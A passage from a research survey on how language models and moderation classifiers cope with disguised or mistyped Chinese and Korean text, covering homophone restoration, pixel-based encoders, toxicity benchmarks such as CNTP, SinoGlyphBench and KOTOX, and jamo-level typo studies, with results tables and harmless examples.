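- **Fine-tuning** combines three simple exercises with about 2,900 worked solutions. The exercises are to write the pinyin of a word, to list similar-sounding words and to fill a gap in a sentence. The larger Qwen2.5-72B wrote the reasoning in the solutions, and people corrected it.
- **Reinforcement learning** has the model write several answers to the same question and strengthens those that earn more than the group's average. It gives separate rewards for the correct format and for each of the four steps, so an answer can earn credit for the right pinyin even if the final word is wrong.

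The table gives the percentage of words restored correctly. The typing errors come from the Weibo posts that Hu and colleagues collected.

| Model | Artificial homophones | Typing errors | Speech recognition errors | Internet homophones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 20.6 |
| Exercises only | 23.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Solutions only | 31.5 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 20.5 |
| Exercises and solutions | 60.8 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 27.7 |
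| With reinforcement learning | 66.2 | 18.3 | 16.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-4o, without this training | 78.6 | 48.4 | 36.6 | 59.9 |

The exercises alone improved the skills they trained but made the model worse on all three kinds of real substitution. They helped only when paired with solutions that showed how to combine the skills. This fits the Phun-Bench results, where models had the separate skills but seldom used them together.

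The full training added 49 points on artificial homophones but only 13 to 15 on real ones, although the second stage included a fifth of the real examples. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in sentence length and in how common the words are. GPT-4o, without special training, scored far higher on every test with real examples, so for this task a larger model helped more than the staged training.

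### C2TU: a word list and a graph

In *Breaking the Cloak!*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) restore disguised words without any training. Their method, C2TU, uses a list of offensive words and a graph that joins characters with the same pinyin, ignoring tone. The graph also joins sounds that speakers of some dialects confuse, such as *n* and *l* or *z* and *zh*.

The program compares every stretch of the text with the listed words of the same length. If each character has an edge to the corresponding character of a listed word, the stretch becomes a candidate. This finds most disguised words but also many ordinary ones. For example, 干净 (gānjìng, "clean") matches 杠精 (gàngjīng), a word for someone who argues about everything.

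A language model then decides which candidates to replace. For each one, the program computes

difference = log P(sentence as written) − log P(sentence with the listed word)

and replaces the candidate only if the result is negative, meaning that the listed word makes the sentence more probable. For a harmless illustration, suppose the list contained 压力 ("pressure") and the text were 鸭梨好大，我想去散步放松一下. Literally, this says "The pear is so big, I want to go for a walk to relax". If the log probability is −30 as written and −22 with 压力 (the numbers are invented), the difference is −8. The second version is then about 3,000 times as probable, and the program makes the change. In a sentence about buying pears, the difference should be positive.

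Scoring the whole sentence matters because a large language model normally predicts each word only from those before it, and here the clue "relax" comes afterwards. With several candidates, the program first makes the replacement with the largest advantage, then recalculates the rest, since each restored word improves the context for the others.

The best version uses Baichuan2-7B, a model from 2023. On the ToxiCloakCN posts, its F1 for restoring whole sentences was 70.0. Simple-CSC, a spelling corrector based on a larger Baichuan2 model, scored 41.3, and GPT-4o with a prompt scored 16.0. A sentence counted as restored only if the system corrected every disguised character and changed nothing else. Replacing Baichuan2 with Qwen3.5-7B lowered the score to 66.7, so a newer model does not always filter the candidates better.

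The filter is essential because without it, the program altered almost a fifth of all characters by mistake, and fewer than 10% of its changes were correct restorations. The filter raised precision to 90% but reduced the share of disguised characters restored from 78% to 64%.

The tests favour C2TU because the programs that disguised the posts chose which words to alter from essentially the same lists that C2TU uses to find them. On real posts, it would miss any offensive word not on its lists, including new slang. It does not handle split characters or emoji, although a graph of look-alike characters extends it to shape-based disguises. Ma, Yu and colleagues measured only how well it restores the text, not whether a classifier makes fewer mistakes on the restored text.

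C2TU is easier to keep up to date than a model trained on HED-COLD. Once someone adds a new word to its list, the graph immediately covers the word's homophones, while a fine-tuned model may need new examples and more training. But C2TU can only look for words on its list. A trained model can in principle classify a comment from its context even if it cannot identify the hidden word.

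## Altered character shapes, read as text and as images, 2021 to 2026

A homophone graph like C2TU's cannot undo 木又寸, a disguise for 树 (shù, "tree"), because the three parts are pronounced *mù*, *yòu* and *cùn* and resemble the character only in appearance. Encoders with glyph vectors, such as ChineseBERT, use pictures of characters, but they look up each picture by index number after the tokenizer has separated the parts. From 2021 on, some researchers removed the tokenizer on the input side and trained models on images of text. Others tested how well general language models handle altered shapes, given as either text or images.

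### Same look, different codes

Computers store each character as a number from the Unicode standard, called a code point. A writer can split 加 (jiā, "add") into 力口, the characters for "strength" and "mouth", or imitate those two with カロ, the Japanese signs for the syllables *ka* and *ro*. On a screen, the three versions differ mainly in spacing. A tokenizer receives only the code points, and the three versions share none. The model therefore gets the token for "add" from 加, tokens for "strength" and "mouth" from 力口, and tokens for two Japanese signs from カロ.

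A model can learn some splits from ordinary text, because Chinese speakers often identify a character by its parts. Someone called 李 (Lǐ) may explain that the name is written 木子. A model can learn much less about カロ from ordinary text.

### Translating from images of text

Salesky, Etter and Post (2021), in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, built a translation model that receives pictures instead of tokens. It works in four steps:

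1. A program draws the sentence as a single line in a greyscale image.
2. It cuts the image into overlapping vertical slices, typically starting a new one every 10 pixels.
3. A small image network turns each slice into a vector.
4. An ordinary translation model processes the vectors and writes the English sentence in tokens.

On clean Chinese text, the visual model translated about as well as ordinary models. Trained on about 200,000 sentence pairs from TED talks, it scored 17.6 BLEU, while the best ordinary model scored 18.3. With 8.7 million training pairs and a different test, the best visual version scored higher, 21.3 to 20.2.

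For the noise tests, Salesky and colleagues trained both models only on clean text, then altered every word that a given change could apply to. The table gives BLEU scores before and after these changes.

| Language and change | Ordinary model | Visual model |
|---|---|---|
| Russian, Latin look-alikes | 25.4 → 1.6 | 25.0 → 22.0 |
| Russian, two adjacent letters swapped | 25.4 → 5.4 | 25.0 → 18.8 |
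| Arabic, vowel marks added | 32.1 → 1.7 | 31.6 → 25.2 |
| Arabic, two adjacent letters swapped | 32.1 → 2.3 | 31.6 → 9.3 |
| Korean, two adjacent syllable blocks swapped | 17.0 → 5.4 | 16.6 → 8.9 |

The visual model did best where the picture barely changed. Arabic vowel marks are optional and correct, and they add only a few dark pixels, but each mark is a separate code point that interrupts the sequence of letters. Swaps change the picture more, and the visual model's score also fell a lot on them, especially in Arabic and Korean. Google's spelling checker raised the ordinary model's score on look-alikes and vowel marks by half a point at most.

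The protection comes from rendering the text as images rather than from cutting it into overlapping slices. When Salesky and colleagues cut the text into overlapping groups of three characters without rendering them as images, the model handled character swaps about as badly as the ordinary model, and slightly worse in most languages.

They did not add noise to Chinese or Japanese. Most words in these languages have only one or two characters, which leaves few characters to swap. The look-alike test covered only Russian.

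On text with natural errors, the advantage almost disappeared. The visual model scored 5.2 on Japanese Reddit comments, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary model. On Russian patent summaries, where 3% of the characters were non-Cyrillic, partly because of image-recognition errors, it scored 10.5 compared with 9.9. Models trained on talks translate forum comments and patents poorly in any case, which leaves less room for a difference to show. But a test that alters every possible word also exaggerates the gain on real text. *Multilingual Pixel Representations for Translation and Effective Cross-lingual Transfer* (Salesky, Verma and colleagues, 2023) later extended the method to a single model for many languages and scripts.

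### PIXEL and its successors

*Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a general pretrained encoder called PIXEL. A program draws the text on a strip 16 pixels high and cuts the strip into square patches. PIXEL learns by redrawing hidden patches, which cover about a quarter of the strip, instead of guessing hidden words as BERT does. It was pretrained on nearly the same English text as BERT.

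In an English test, Rust and colleagues replaced letters with look-alikes and had PIXEL and BERT label each word's part of speech. PIXEL stayed above 92% accuracy, while BERT fell to 38%. Both models had been fine-tuned on text altered in the same way, so the result doesn't show protection against disguises absent from training. PIXEL can also perform poorly on text in an unfamiliar font if it isn't fine-tuned first.

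PIXEL adapted surprisingly well to Chinese for a model trained on English. After fine-tuning, it labelled 92.8% of Chinese words correctly, compared with 58.6% for an English BERT whose tokenizer replaced 73% of the Chinese input with an "unknown" marker. The result shows that reading text as images avoids gaps in a vocabulary, but it does not show that PIXEL can compete with an encoder made for Chinese.

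A later version, PIXEL-M4, was trained on English, Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese (*Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models*, 2025). In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), Kesen, Kunz and colleagues trained models on up to sixteen languages and gave each Chinese character its own image patch. With that layout, replacing a character with a look-alike changes a few pixels in one patch, while splitting it into its components fills two or three patches. Reading text as images should therefore protect less against splits than against look-alikes. Kesen and colleagues evaluated their models on standard datasets, not on altered characters.

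Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Clean Accuracy* that this robustness comes with drawbacks. When a program made typing errors in English text at a rate of 40%, BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on film reviews and PIXEL only 3.5%. But PIXEL was hard to fine-tune. Nine of ten runs succeeded at one learning rate, and none did at a rate one quarter higher, while every BERT run succeeded. PIXEL-M4 also did poorly on clean Chinese. After fine-tuning on English, it correctly judged whether one Chinese sentence follows from another in 40.4% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers and 69.7% for XLM-R, an ordinary multilingual encoder.

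Models that generate text can also read it as images. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, drew each word as a separate image and compared their model's perplexity with that of an ordinary model. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well. When they replaced one character in ten, the ordinary model's perplexity rose from 269 to 18,581, while the image-based model's rose only from 139 to 185. *MIXAR* (2026) also reports that an image-based model withstood look-alike characters better than models with tokenizers. Both tests used English, as did those of PIXEL and of Tang and colleagues. The evidence on altered Chinese characters comes from tests of general language models.

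### CNTP and the cost of a few training examples

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, tested nine language models on Chinese posts containing insults or hate. They had GPT-4o-mini pick out the toxic words in 2,533 posts, and a program then altered those words in eight ways. Four native speakers rated the readability of the results from 1 to 5, and the team discarded any text that scored below 3. The resulting collection, CNTP, has 20,087 altered posts.

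The table gives the average readability and the share of toxic posts detected, averaged over the nine models when their instructions were in Chinese. The examples are harmless stand-ins.

| Change | Example | Readability | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 86.2 |
| Similar shape | 也 for 池 ("pond") | 3.7 | 69.3 |
| Split character | 木又寸 for 树 ("tree") | 3.5 | 69.4 |
| Traditional character | 樂 for 乐 ("happy") | 4.5 | 89.7 |
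| Homophone | 克比 for 科比 ("Kobe") | 4.2 | 51.3 |
| Initials of the pinyin | *sr* for 生日 ("birthday") | 3.5 | 56.5 |
| Full pinyin | *kebi* for 科比 | 4.4 | 79.4 |
| Characters reordered | 海上 for 上海 ("Shanghai") | 3.8 | 77.5 |
| Emoji | a picture of a cow for 牛 ("cow") | 3.9 | 73.6 |

Changing the shapes of characters noticeably hurt the models' performance, but substituting homophones hurt it about twice as much, even though people found the homophones easier to read. Traditional characters caused no loss, presumably because the models were trained on plenty of text from Taiwan and Hong Kong. GPT-4o detected 72.6% of the altered posts on average when the instructions were in Chinese, but only 44.3% when they were in English.

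#### Flagging harmless text

Yang and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o-mini with very little data. They fine-tuned it on 10, 20 or 40 altered examples. They also tried putting ten examples of each change into the prompt without fine-tuning. In a third approach, the prompt told the model to look for signs of toxicity and restore the disguised words before judging the post. The table gives detection rates for three of the changes and, in the last column, the share of harmless posts that the model wrongly flagged.

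| Method | Split | Initials | Emoji | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 59.0 | 50.5 | 73.5 | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98.1 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 30.6 |
| Fine-tuned on 40 examples | 99.4 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 31.3 |
| Examples in the prompt | 87.1 | 92.5 | 88.4 | 4.0 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 97.3 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 3.2 |

Ten examples were enough to make the model flag nearly a third of harmless posts that had not been run through the disguising program. The fine-tuned model flagged one admiring comment about someone who runs five kilometres a day, because the writer had joked that their own leg would break, using an emoji for the word "leg".

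The fine-tuned model had also not learned to read the disguises. Native speakers who checked its explanations found that it had misread the altered text in 74% of cases with split characters, 63% with initials and 43% with emoji. It had mostly learned to label posts toxic more often. CNTP's altered posts are all toxic, so the training examples probably were too, and training on only toxic examples would not penalize the model for labelling harmless posts toxic.

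The false alarms matter because most posts on a platform are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are toxic and use split characters. At the rates in the table, the original model would catch 59 of them and wrongly flag 268 harmless posts. After fine-tuning on ten examples, it would catch 98 and wrongly flag about 3,000. With the step-by-step prompt, it would catch 97 and wrongly flag 312.

Yang and colleagues conclude that both fine-tuning and examples in the prompt make models overcorrect, but their false-alarm figures support this only for fine-tuning. The prompts left many misreadings, though the step-by-step version reduced them to 48% for split characters and 13% for emoji. That version named both types of disguise in its instructions, so the test does not show how well it would work on others.

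The experiment also does not count against robustness training in general. Forty examples are very few, and Yang and colleagues say larger sets might give better results. Training on HED-COLD, which includes disguised inoffensive sentences, did not make models worse on ordinary posts. The lesson for anyone training a filter is to include disguised harmless text and measure false alarms.

### SinoGlyphBench

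Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, looked at shape alone, in more detail and with newer models. They took 980 posts from CNTP, PCR-ToxiCN (which contains real homophone disguises) and one other collection. Each post is labelled "hostile" (attacks a social group), "abusive" (insults or threatens without targeting a group), "benign" or "context-dependent". Only the first two labels count as harmful.

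A program made altered versions of each post by splitting characters into Chinese components, as in 力口, or by replacing components with look-alikes from other scripts, as in カロ. It altered only the words on which the verdict depends, only the rest of the post, or both. The models received each version as text and, if they accept images, also as a picture.

People can read these forms, at least one at a time. Two annotators saw 572 altered characters without context and named the original in 99.13% of their answers. This sets a high standard for the models, but it is weaker evidence than it seems of how well people read whole posts. Wang and colleagues had already removed forms that they could not recognise, and they did not time the annotators on full sentences. Their error rates for the two types also imply that only about 30 of the 572 forms used foreign look-alikes.

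#### Decisions lost and gained

The main result comes from 12 models and 176,916 paired evaluations, each comparing a model's decision on an original post with its decision on an altered version. The models kept 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the originals. On the altered versions, they missed harmful posts 6.1 percentage points more often and wrongly flagged harmless or unclear ones 4.7 points more often.

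The models lost almost a quarter of their correct decisions, but accuracy fell only 5 points, from about 50% to 45%, because many wrong decisions became correct. About 22,000 decisions changed from correct to wrong, and about 13,000 changed from wrong to correct. When a model is nearly undecided between two labels, almost any change to the text may switch its decision, and a switch from "hostile" to "abusive" counts as an error even though both labels mean harm. The labels themselves are also uncertain. Two annotators agreed on them only modestly before discussing their differences, and the models matched the "abusive" label on just 29.6% of the unaltered posts that had it. For a filter, the changes in missed harm and false alarms are more useful than either overall figure.

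The damage depended on where the changes fell:

| Altered part of the post | Accuracy lost (points) | Correct decisions kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the decisive words | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Only the other words | 2.1 | 81.6 |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3 |

Altering the decisive words reduced accuracy about twice as much as altering the others, and the share of characters changed does not explain the difference. Altering both raised the rate of missed harm by 12.5 points. This supports RoCBert's pretraining method of attacking informative words.

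False alarms, by contrast, rose by about 5 points whether the program altered the decisive words or only the others. Perhaps some models treat strange writing as a sign of bad intent, as the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini seems to have done. Wang and colleagues warn against building filters that work this way, because people often mix scripts and play with typography for innocent reasons.

#### Text or image, with or without a warning

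Wang and colleagues compared text with images on a subset of 157 posts with the same number of changeable characters in both parts. They also tried a prompt warning the model that the writing might be deliberately disguised. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions kept.

| Input | Split characters | Look-alikes from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.6 | 76.2 |
| Text, with warning | 84.6 | 77.6 |
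| Image | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| Image, with warning | 79.6 | 81.7 |

Foreign look-alikes were clearly harder than splits when the models read text, but slightly easier when they read images. This is probably because 力口 and カロ look almost the same in a picture and differ only in their character codes. Only ten of the 12 models accept images, but the pattern holds for those ten alone. Reading images instead of text raised their scores by 4 to 5 points on look-alikes and lowered them by about as much on splits. A filter that reads every post as an image would therefore handle look-alikes better but splits worse.

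The warning raised the figures by only 1 to 1.5 points on average, but it helped some models much more. When all parts of a post contained look-alikes, GPT-5.5 kept 66.7% of its correct decisions without the warning and 76.8% with it. In a smaller test with two models of the Intern family, adding specific examples of altered characters to the warning made it less effective on text. Changing the font of the images helped in some conditions and hurt in others.

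Wang and colleagues also had each model write down the text it saw, the message it thought the writer meant, and its verdict, then identified the first step that went wrong. In 25% of cases, the model misread the visible text, in 12% it restored the wrong message, and in 33% it got both roughly right but gave the wrong verdict. The last group is probably large because the models also often disagreed with the labels on unaltered posts, so it should not count as damage done by the disguise.

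#### Differences between models

The averages cover a wide range of results. The table gives results for four of the models on text without a warning, with both parts of the post altered.

| Model | Splits: decisions kept (%) | Look-alikes: decisions kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9 | 43.3 |

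Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was hardly affected by splits, even though Wang and colleagues gave it no special training or prompt. Newer flagship models have appeared since the study came out in September 2026, and some may do at least as well. Wang and colleagues varied only the prompts, the fonts and the form of the input, and trained no model on altered shapes. It is therefore still unknown whether such training could bring a weaker, cheaper model up to Gemini's level without the false alarms seen with CNTP.

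## Korean: errors inside the syllable block

Korean typists enter every syllable letter by letter, whereas in Chinese, splitting a character into its parts is a way to disguise it. The Korean script, Hangul, groups consonant and vowel letters, called jamo, into square blocks of one syllable each. A block contains an initial consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. When someone types ㄱ (*g*), ㅏ (*a*) and ㅁ (*m*), the input method assembles them into 감 (*gam*), the first half of 감기 (*gamgi*, "a cold").

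A wrong keystroke therefore changes the inside of a block. If the typist misses the ㅁ, the screen shows 가기 (*gagi*, "going"), which is also a valid word form. If the typist hits ㅁ before ㅏ, the first two consonants cannot form a block, so the screen shows ㄱ마기, with a loose ㄱ at the front.

The first kind of error is hard to notice partly because Korean inflection also often changes only part of a block, so a single missing letter can easily turn one correct verb form into another. For example, dropping the final ㅆ from 잤다 ("slept") gives 자다 ("sleep"). *SCRIPT* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined a corpus of 3 million words and found that when inflection changed a syllable, it changed only part of the block in 93% of cases.

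### What the tokenizer receives

Computers normally store a finished block as one character. Combining 19 initial consonants, 21 vowels and 28 possible endings (27 finals or none) gives 11,172 blocks. According to *KR-BERT* (2020), multilingual BERT's vocabulary has only 1,187 of them. A tokenizer can split an unknown English word into letters, but it cannot split a missing block, because the block is a single character.

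*Don't be a Fool* (Yu, Choi and Kim, 2024) shows how a Korean BERT tokenizer handles altered words, using two disguised forms of 쓰레기 ("rubbish"). Typos can take the same two forms.

| Written form | What has changed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 쓰레기 | Nothing | 쓰레기 |
| 쓸레기 | An extra ㄹ makes another valid block | 쓸 + 레기 |
| ㅆㅡ레기 | The first block falls apart | One marker for "unknown" |

In the second row, the model receives two pieces that have little to do with rubbish. In the third row, the whole word is lost, including the two undamaged syllables, because this kind of tokenizer substitutes the marker for any word it cannot build entirely from its vocabulary. Many large language models avoid the marker by breaking unfamiliar symbols into bytes, but the resulting fragments seldom appeared in their training data.

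The obvious remedy is to give the model the individual letters. This is easier in Korean than in Chinese because software can split a Korean block into letters with simple arithmetic, while sub-character tokenizers for Chinese need a separate code for sound or shape.

### Learning from generated typos

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Handling Out-Of-Vocabulary Problem in Hangeul Word Embeddings*, combined this remedy with training on artificial errors. A program swapped, added or dropped jamo to make at least 10 to 25 typos for each word, in proportions taken from an earlier study of Korean search queries. A small network then read the jamo of either the word or one of its typos and produced a vector w. Training moved this towards the vector v that an existing model had already learned for the correct word, by minimising

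loss = Σ ‖w − v‖²

over all words. The network also learned to predict the neighbouring words, as ordinary word vectors do.

Kwon and colleagues tested the vectors on film reviews in which they replaced up to 40% of the words with typos. The best vectors without typo training, which also used jamo, scored 68.8 on the unaltered reviews and 62.3 at the highest noise level. The new vectors scored 68.3 and 64.2, so typo training raised the score by about two points on the noisiest text and lowered it by half a point on the unaltered reviews. Those unaltered reviews already contained their writers' own typos and slang, so the results provide no evidence that the training helped with people's real errors.

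Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Korean Out-of-Vocabulary Words with Phoneme Representation Learning*, later tested vectors on texts containing words outside a large vocabulary, not all of which were typos. The vectors of Kwon and colleagues beat jamo vectors without typo training by 2.5 points at detecting offensive comments and by 0.8 on film reviews, but scored 12 points lower at sorting texts by topic.

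An encoder can also gain some robustness from jamo without any typo training. KOMBO (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) takes three jamo per syllable, with a blank if there is no final consonant, and combines them into one vector in writing order. The table shows accuracy in percent at judging whether one sentence follows from another, before and after a program introduced typos at a rate of 40%.

| Input to the encoder | Clean | Wrong key | Extra letter | Letters swapped | Letter missing |
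|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of words | 73.8 | 62.1 | 64.6 | 54.4 | 54.9 |
| Whole syllables | 72.6 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 54.8 | 54.7 |
| Jamo, not combined | 64.7 | 61.4 | 60.5 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| KOMBO | 73.8 | 68.1 | 67.7 | 54.5 | 54.9 |

Combining the letters into syllables recovers the accuracy that a plain jamo model loses on clean text. It also helps a lot when the typist hits a wrong key, but not when letters are missing or in the wrong order.

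### KOTOX: learning to read disguises

Korean writers also alter blocks on purpose, and exposure to informal writing gives a model some protection. Yu and colleagues compared two Korean BERT models, one pretrained on clean text and the other on noisy text such as online comments. When a program disguised 60% of the words in a post, the clean-text model's F1 score for detecting offensive language fell from 78.6 to 68.0, and the noisy-text model's fell from 79.6 to 71.3. The clean-text model's score on disguised posts rose to 71.2 when its classifier also used the output of the encoder's first layer, which stays closer to the individual tokens.

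Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, trained models on disguised text. They collected examples from sites such as Agoda and Google Maps, where Koreans write reviews in altered spelling, and derived 17 obfuscation rules in five classes. The last column of the table shows how often one of their trained classifiers, HateBERT, misjudged texts with each class of change.

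| Class | Harmless example | Errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 한국인 ("Korean person") → 헌쿡인 | 27 |
| Shape | 귀엽다 ("cute") → 커엽다 | 29 |
| Other scripts and languages | 수상해 ("suspicious") → 水상해; 水 is read *su* | 29 |
| Order and spacing | 오랜만에 ("after a long time") → 오만랜에 | 35 |
| Added symbols | Hearts, brackets or emoticons around words | 36 |

The resulting dataset, KOTOX, starts from 2,294 pairs of a toxic sentence and a neutral counterpart. A program disguised both sentences of each pair three times, applying two, three or four rules. This gave 6,882 groups, each containing a neutral sentence, a toxic sentence and a disguised version of each. Half of the disguised sentences are harmless, so a classifier trained on these data cannot succeed by doing what GPT-4o-mini did after training on a few disguised Chinese posts, which was to flag everything that looked odd.

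#### Detection

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three classifiers on either the original sentences or the disguised ones. The table gives F1 scores after each kind of training, in that order.

| Classifier | Original sentences | Disguised sentences |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 76.7 → 77.2 | 65.9 → 71.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.9 → 92.0 | 70.0 → 85.0 |
| XLM-R | 95.1 → 96.3 | 53.7 → 89.6 |

Training on disguises improved all three models' scores on disguised text and did not lower their scores on ordinary text. XLM-R's gain of 36 points is unreliable because its score without this training varied between runs with a standard deviation of 27 points. RoBERTa's gain of 15 points is a better guide to the benefit. The same rules produced the training and test disguises, as in most of the Chinese experiments.

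#### Restoration

In the restoration task, the model receives a disguised neutral sentence and must write the original. Lee and colleagues measured the results with chrF, a score from 0 to 100 based on the short character sequences that two texts share. They also tested 144 disguised reviews written by real users. The table gives chrF scores without and with fine-tuning on KOTOX.

| Model | KOTOX | Real reviews |
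|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 → 36.3 | 11.4 → 22.0 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 7.6 → 34.4 | 5.8 → 29.4 |
| Bllossom | 14.1 → 40.0 | 15.8 → 30.6 |

Between half and nine tenths of the improvement carried over to the real reviews. This is encouraging evidence for training on artificial disguises, although the reviews came from the same kinds of site as the examples on which the rules were based. No comparable test covered the detection of abuse that users had disguised.

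The fine-tuned models were still far from reliable. GPT-4.1 scored 52.6 on KOTOX with just five examples in the prompt, and three native speakers averaged 82.1 on a sample of 500. When the trained Qwen model failed, it usually wrote fluent Korean with invented content and seldom left a disguise in place, so a person reading only the output would have no reason to suspect a mistake. In one case, it turned a disguised 넷플릭스 ("Netflix") into 내부 ("inside").

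#### Detoxification

The third task, rewriting a disguised toxic sentence as a neutral one, had the worst results. Fine-tuning raised chrF from between 3 and 7 to between 14 and 16. It also lowered toxicity, as scored by Google's Perspective service, for all three models (from 9.9 to 4.4 for Qwen, for example). But the models had mostly learned to remove the disguise and leave the insult, and 80% of the outputs were still closer to the toxic original than to the neutral target.

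### Typos in 35,030 exam questions

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, August 2026) measured how ordinary typos affect newer models. It used KMMLU, a collection of 35,030 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams in 45 subjects. A program added errors to the questions but not to the answer choices. It made five types of error, each at five rates from 5% to 25% of the syllables (or of the spaces, for missing spaces), which gave 875,750 altered questions.

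For each type, the table shows an example, the type's share of real keyboard errors in a Korean collection of typing and dictation mistakes, and the accuracy of EXAONE-3.5-7.8B averaged over the five intensities. Each example is the start of a sentence about recovering from a cold. The shares add up to more than 100% because one error can belong to several types.

| Error | 감기가 다 becomes | Share of real errors (%) | Accuracy (%) |
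|---|---|---|---|
| None | 감기가 다 | – | 47.2 |
| Neighbouring key | 검기가 다 | 39.5 | 43.7 |
| Final consonant missing | 가기가 다 | 19.6 | 43.3 |
| Letter repeated | 감ㅁ기가 다 | 12.9 | 45.3 |
| Space missing | 감기가다 | 43.5 | 46.9 |
| Letters in the wrong order | ㄱㅁㅏ기가 다 | 3.9 | 41.4 |

The largest loss was 10.0 points, for this model at the highest intensity. Guessing among four answers gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its accuracy above chance. The other three models, EXAONE-3.5-2.4B, A.X-3.1-Light and Qwen3-4B, also lost accuracy steadily as the errors increased. Larger size did not prevent these losses. Putting letters in the wrong order lowered the smaller EXAONE model's accuracy by 3.5 points on average and the larger one's by 5.8. Two much bigger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, showed the same pattern.

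Everyday typing errors probably do less damage than these figures suggest, because the most harmful type is the rarest and the most common type does almost no harm. The program also left ㄱㅁㅏ as three separate letters, whereas a normal input method would have joined the last two into 마.

#### Correction and warnings

Lee and Lee first tried to repair the questions with KoGEC, a Korean grammar correction model. It fixed some loose letters but tended to overlook errors that produced valid syllables, such as 주시배당 for 주식배당 ("stock dividend"). In a badly damaged question about accounting information, it dropped the word "accounting" and produced a fluent question about information in general. Correction lowered all four models' accuracy on neighbouring-key errors by 0.5 to 1.2 points and never raised accuracy on any error type by more than half a point.

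Warning the model in the prompt that the question might contain typos did little better. A.X-3.1-Light gained 0.4 to 1.2 points on damaged questions, but it gained 1.3 on clean ones, so the warning was not helping it handle typos. Qwen3-4B did worse on every type with the warning. On a second test of mathematical problems, the warning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on clean questions from 34% to 18%.

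#### Detecting typos inside the model

The models' internal vectors nevertheless show clear traces of the errors. At each layer, a language model computes a vector h for the last token of the prompt, which also reflects the text before it. Lee and Lee chose the layer where the vectors for clean and damaged questions were furthest apart relative to their spread. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that weights the numbers in h and adds them up:

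P(typo) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a·h + b))

Only the weights a and the constant b are learned. The training data came from 176 general-knowledge questions that are not in KMMLU.

Lee and Lee checked whether the probe could recognise unfamiliar errors by training it on three of the four error types that alter letters and testing it on the fourth. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen damaged question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The mean over the four types was between 0.905 and 0.943, depending on the model. Missing final consonants were the hardest to detect, as expected, because removing one always leaves a valid syllable. When only 5% of the syllables were altered, AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.85.

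The probe detected more than which questions the model would get wrong. Typos moved the vectors in much the same direction whether or not the model answered correctly, and this direction differed from the one that separated right from wrong answers on clean questions.

#### Sending suspect questions to longer reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning before the answer raised accuracy for every model and every type of error, but it can take up to 1,024 tokens, compared with at most 8 for a direct answer. Lee and Lee therefore had the model reason first only when the probe's P(typo) exceeded a threshold. This shortened the output by about 37% on average compared with reasoning about every question, and kept much of the accuracy gain on questions with errors.

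However, reasoning also raises scores on clean questions, so a higher score on damaged ones doesn't necessarily mean that the model has overcome the typos. The table, calculated from Lee and Lee's results, separates the two effects. All figures are in percentage points, and the typo figures are averages over the four types that alter letters.

| Model | Gain from reasoning, clean | Gain from reasoning, typos | Loss from typos, direct answers | Loss from typos, with reasoning |
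|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 7.6 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.2 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

Reasoning reduced the performance lost to typos only in the larger EXAONE model. It helped the other three models more on clean questions than on questions with typos, so the performance gap between the two kinds of question widened.

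The switch can hide the harm done by typos. When A.X-3.1-Light reasoned about every question, it scored 52.5% on questions with neighbouring-key errors and 57.1% on clean ones. With the switch, it scored 49.8% and 49.6%, but it was reasoning about most of the damaged questions and few of the clean ones.

Reasoning does repair some damaged questions. In one case, Qwen3-4B reconstructed a question full of loose letters about which device does not enter data into a computer, and correctly chose the plotter. Lee and Lee also ran a stricter test on 7,311 questions that all four models had answered correctly without typos, so any gain from reasoning had to come from recovering damaged questions. They compared the probe with a switch that sent the same number of questions to reasoning at random. The probe scored almost the same as the random switch at the lowest intensity and 0.8 to 2.3 points higher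 at the highest. Part of this advantage may come from leaving alone questions that the model could still answer directly, since reasoning sometimes turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

Lee and Lee changed how the language models are used but trained only the probe, so their results do not test whether training the models on noisy Korean text would protect them. The method also needs access to a model's internal vectors, which companies do not normally provide when they offer a model only as an online service.

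## Arabic, Tibetan and other scripts

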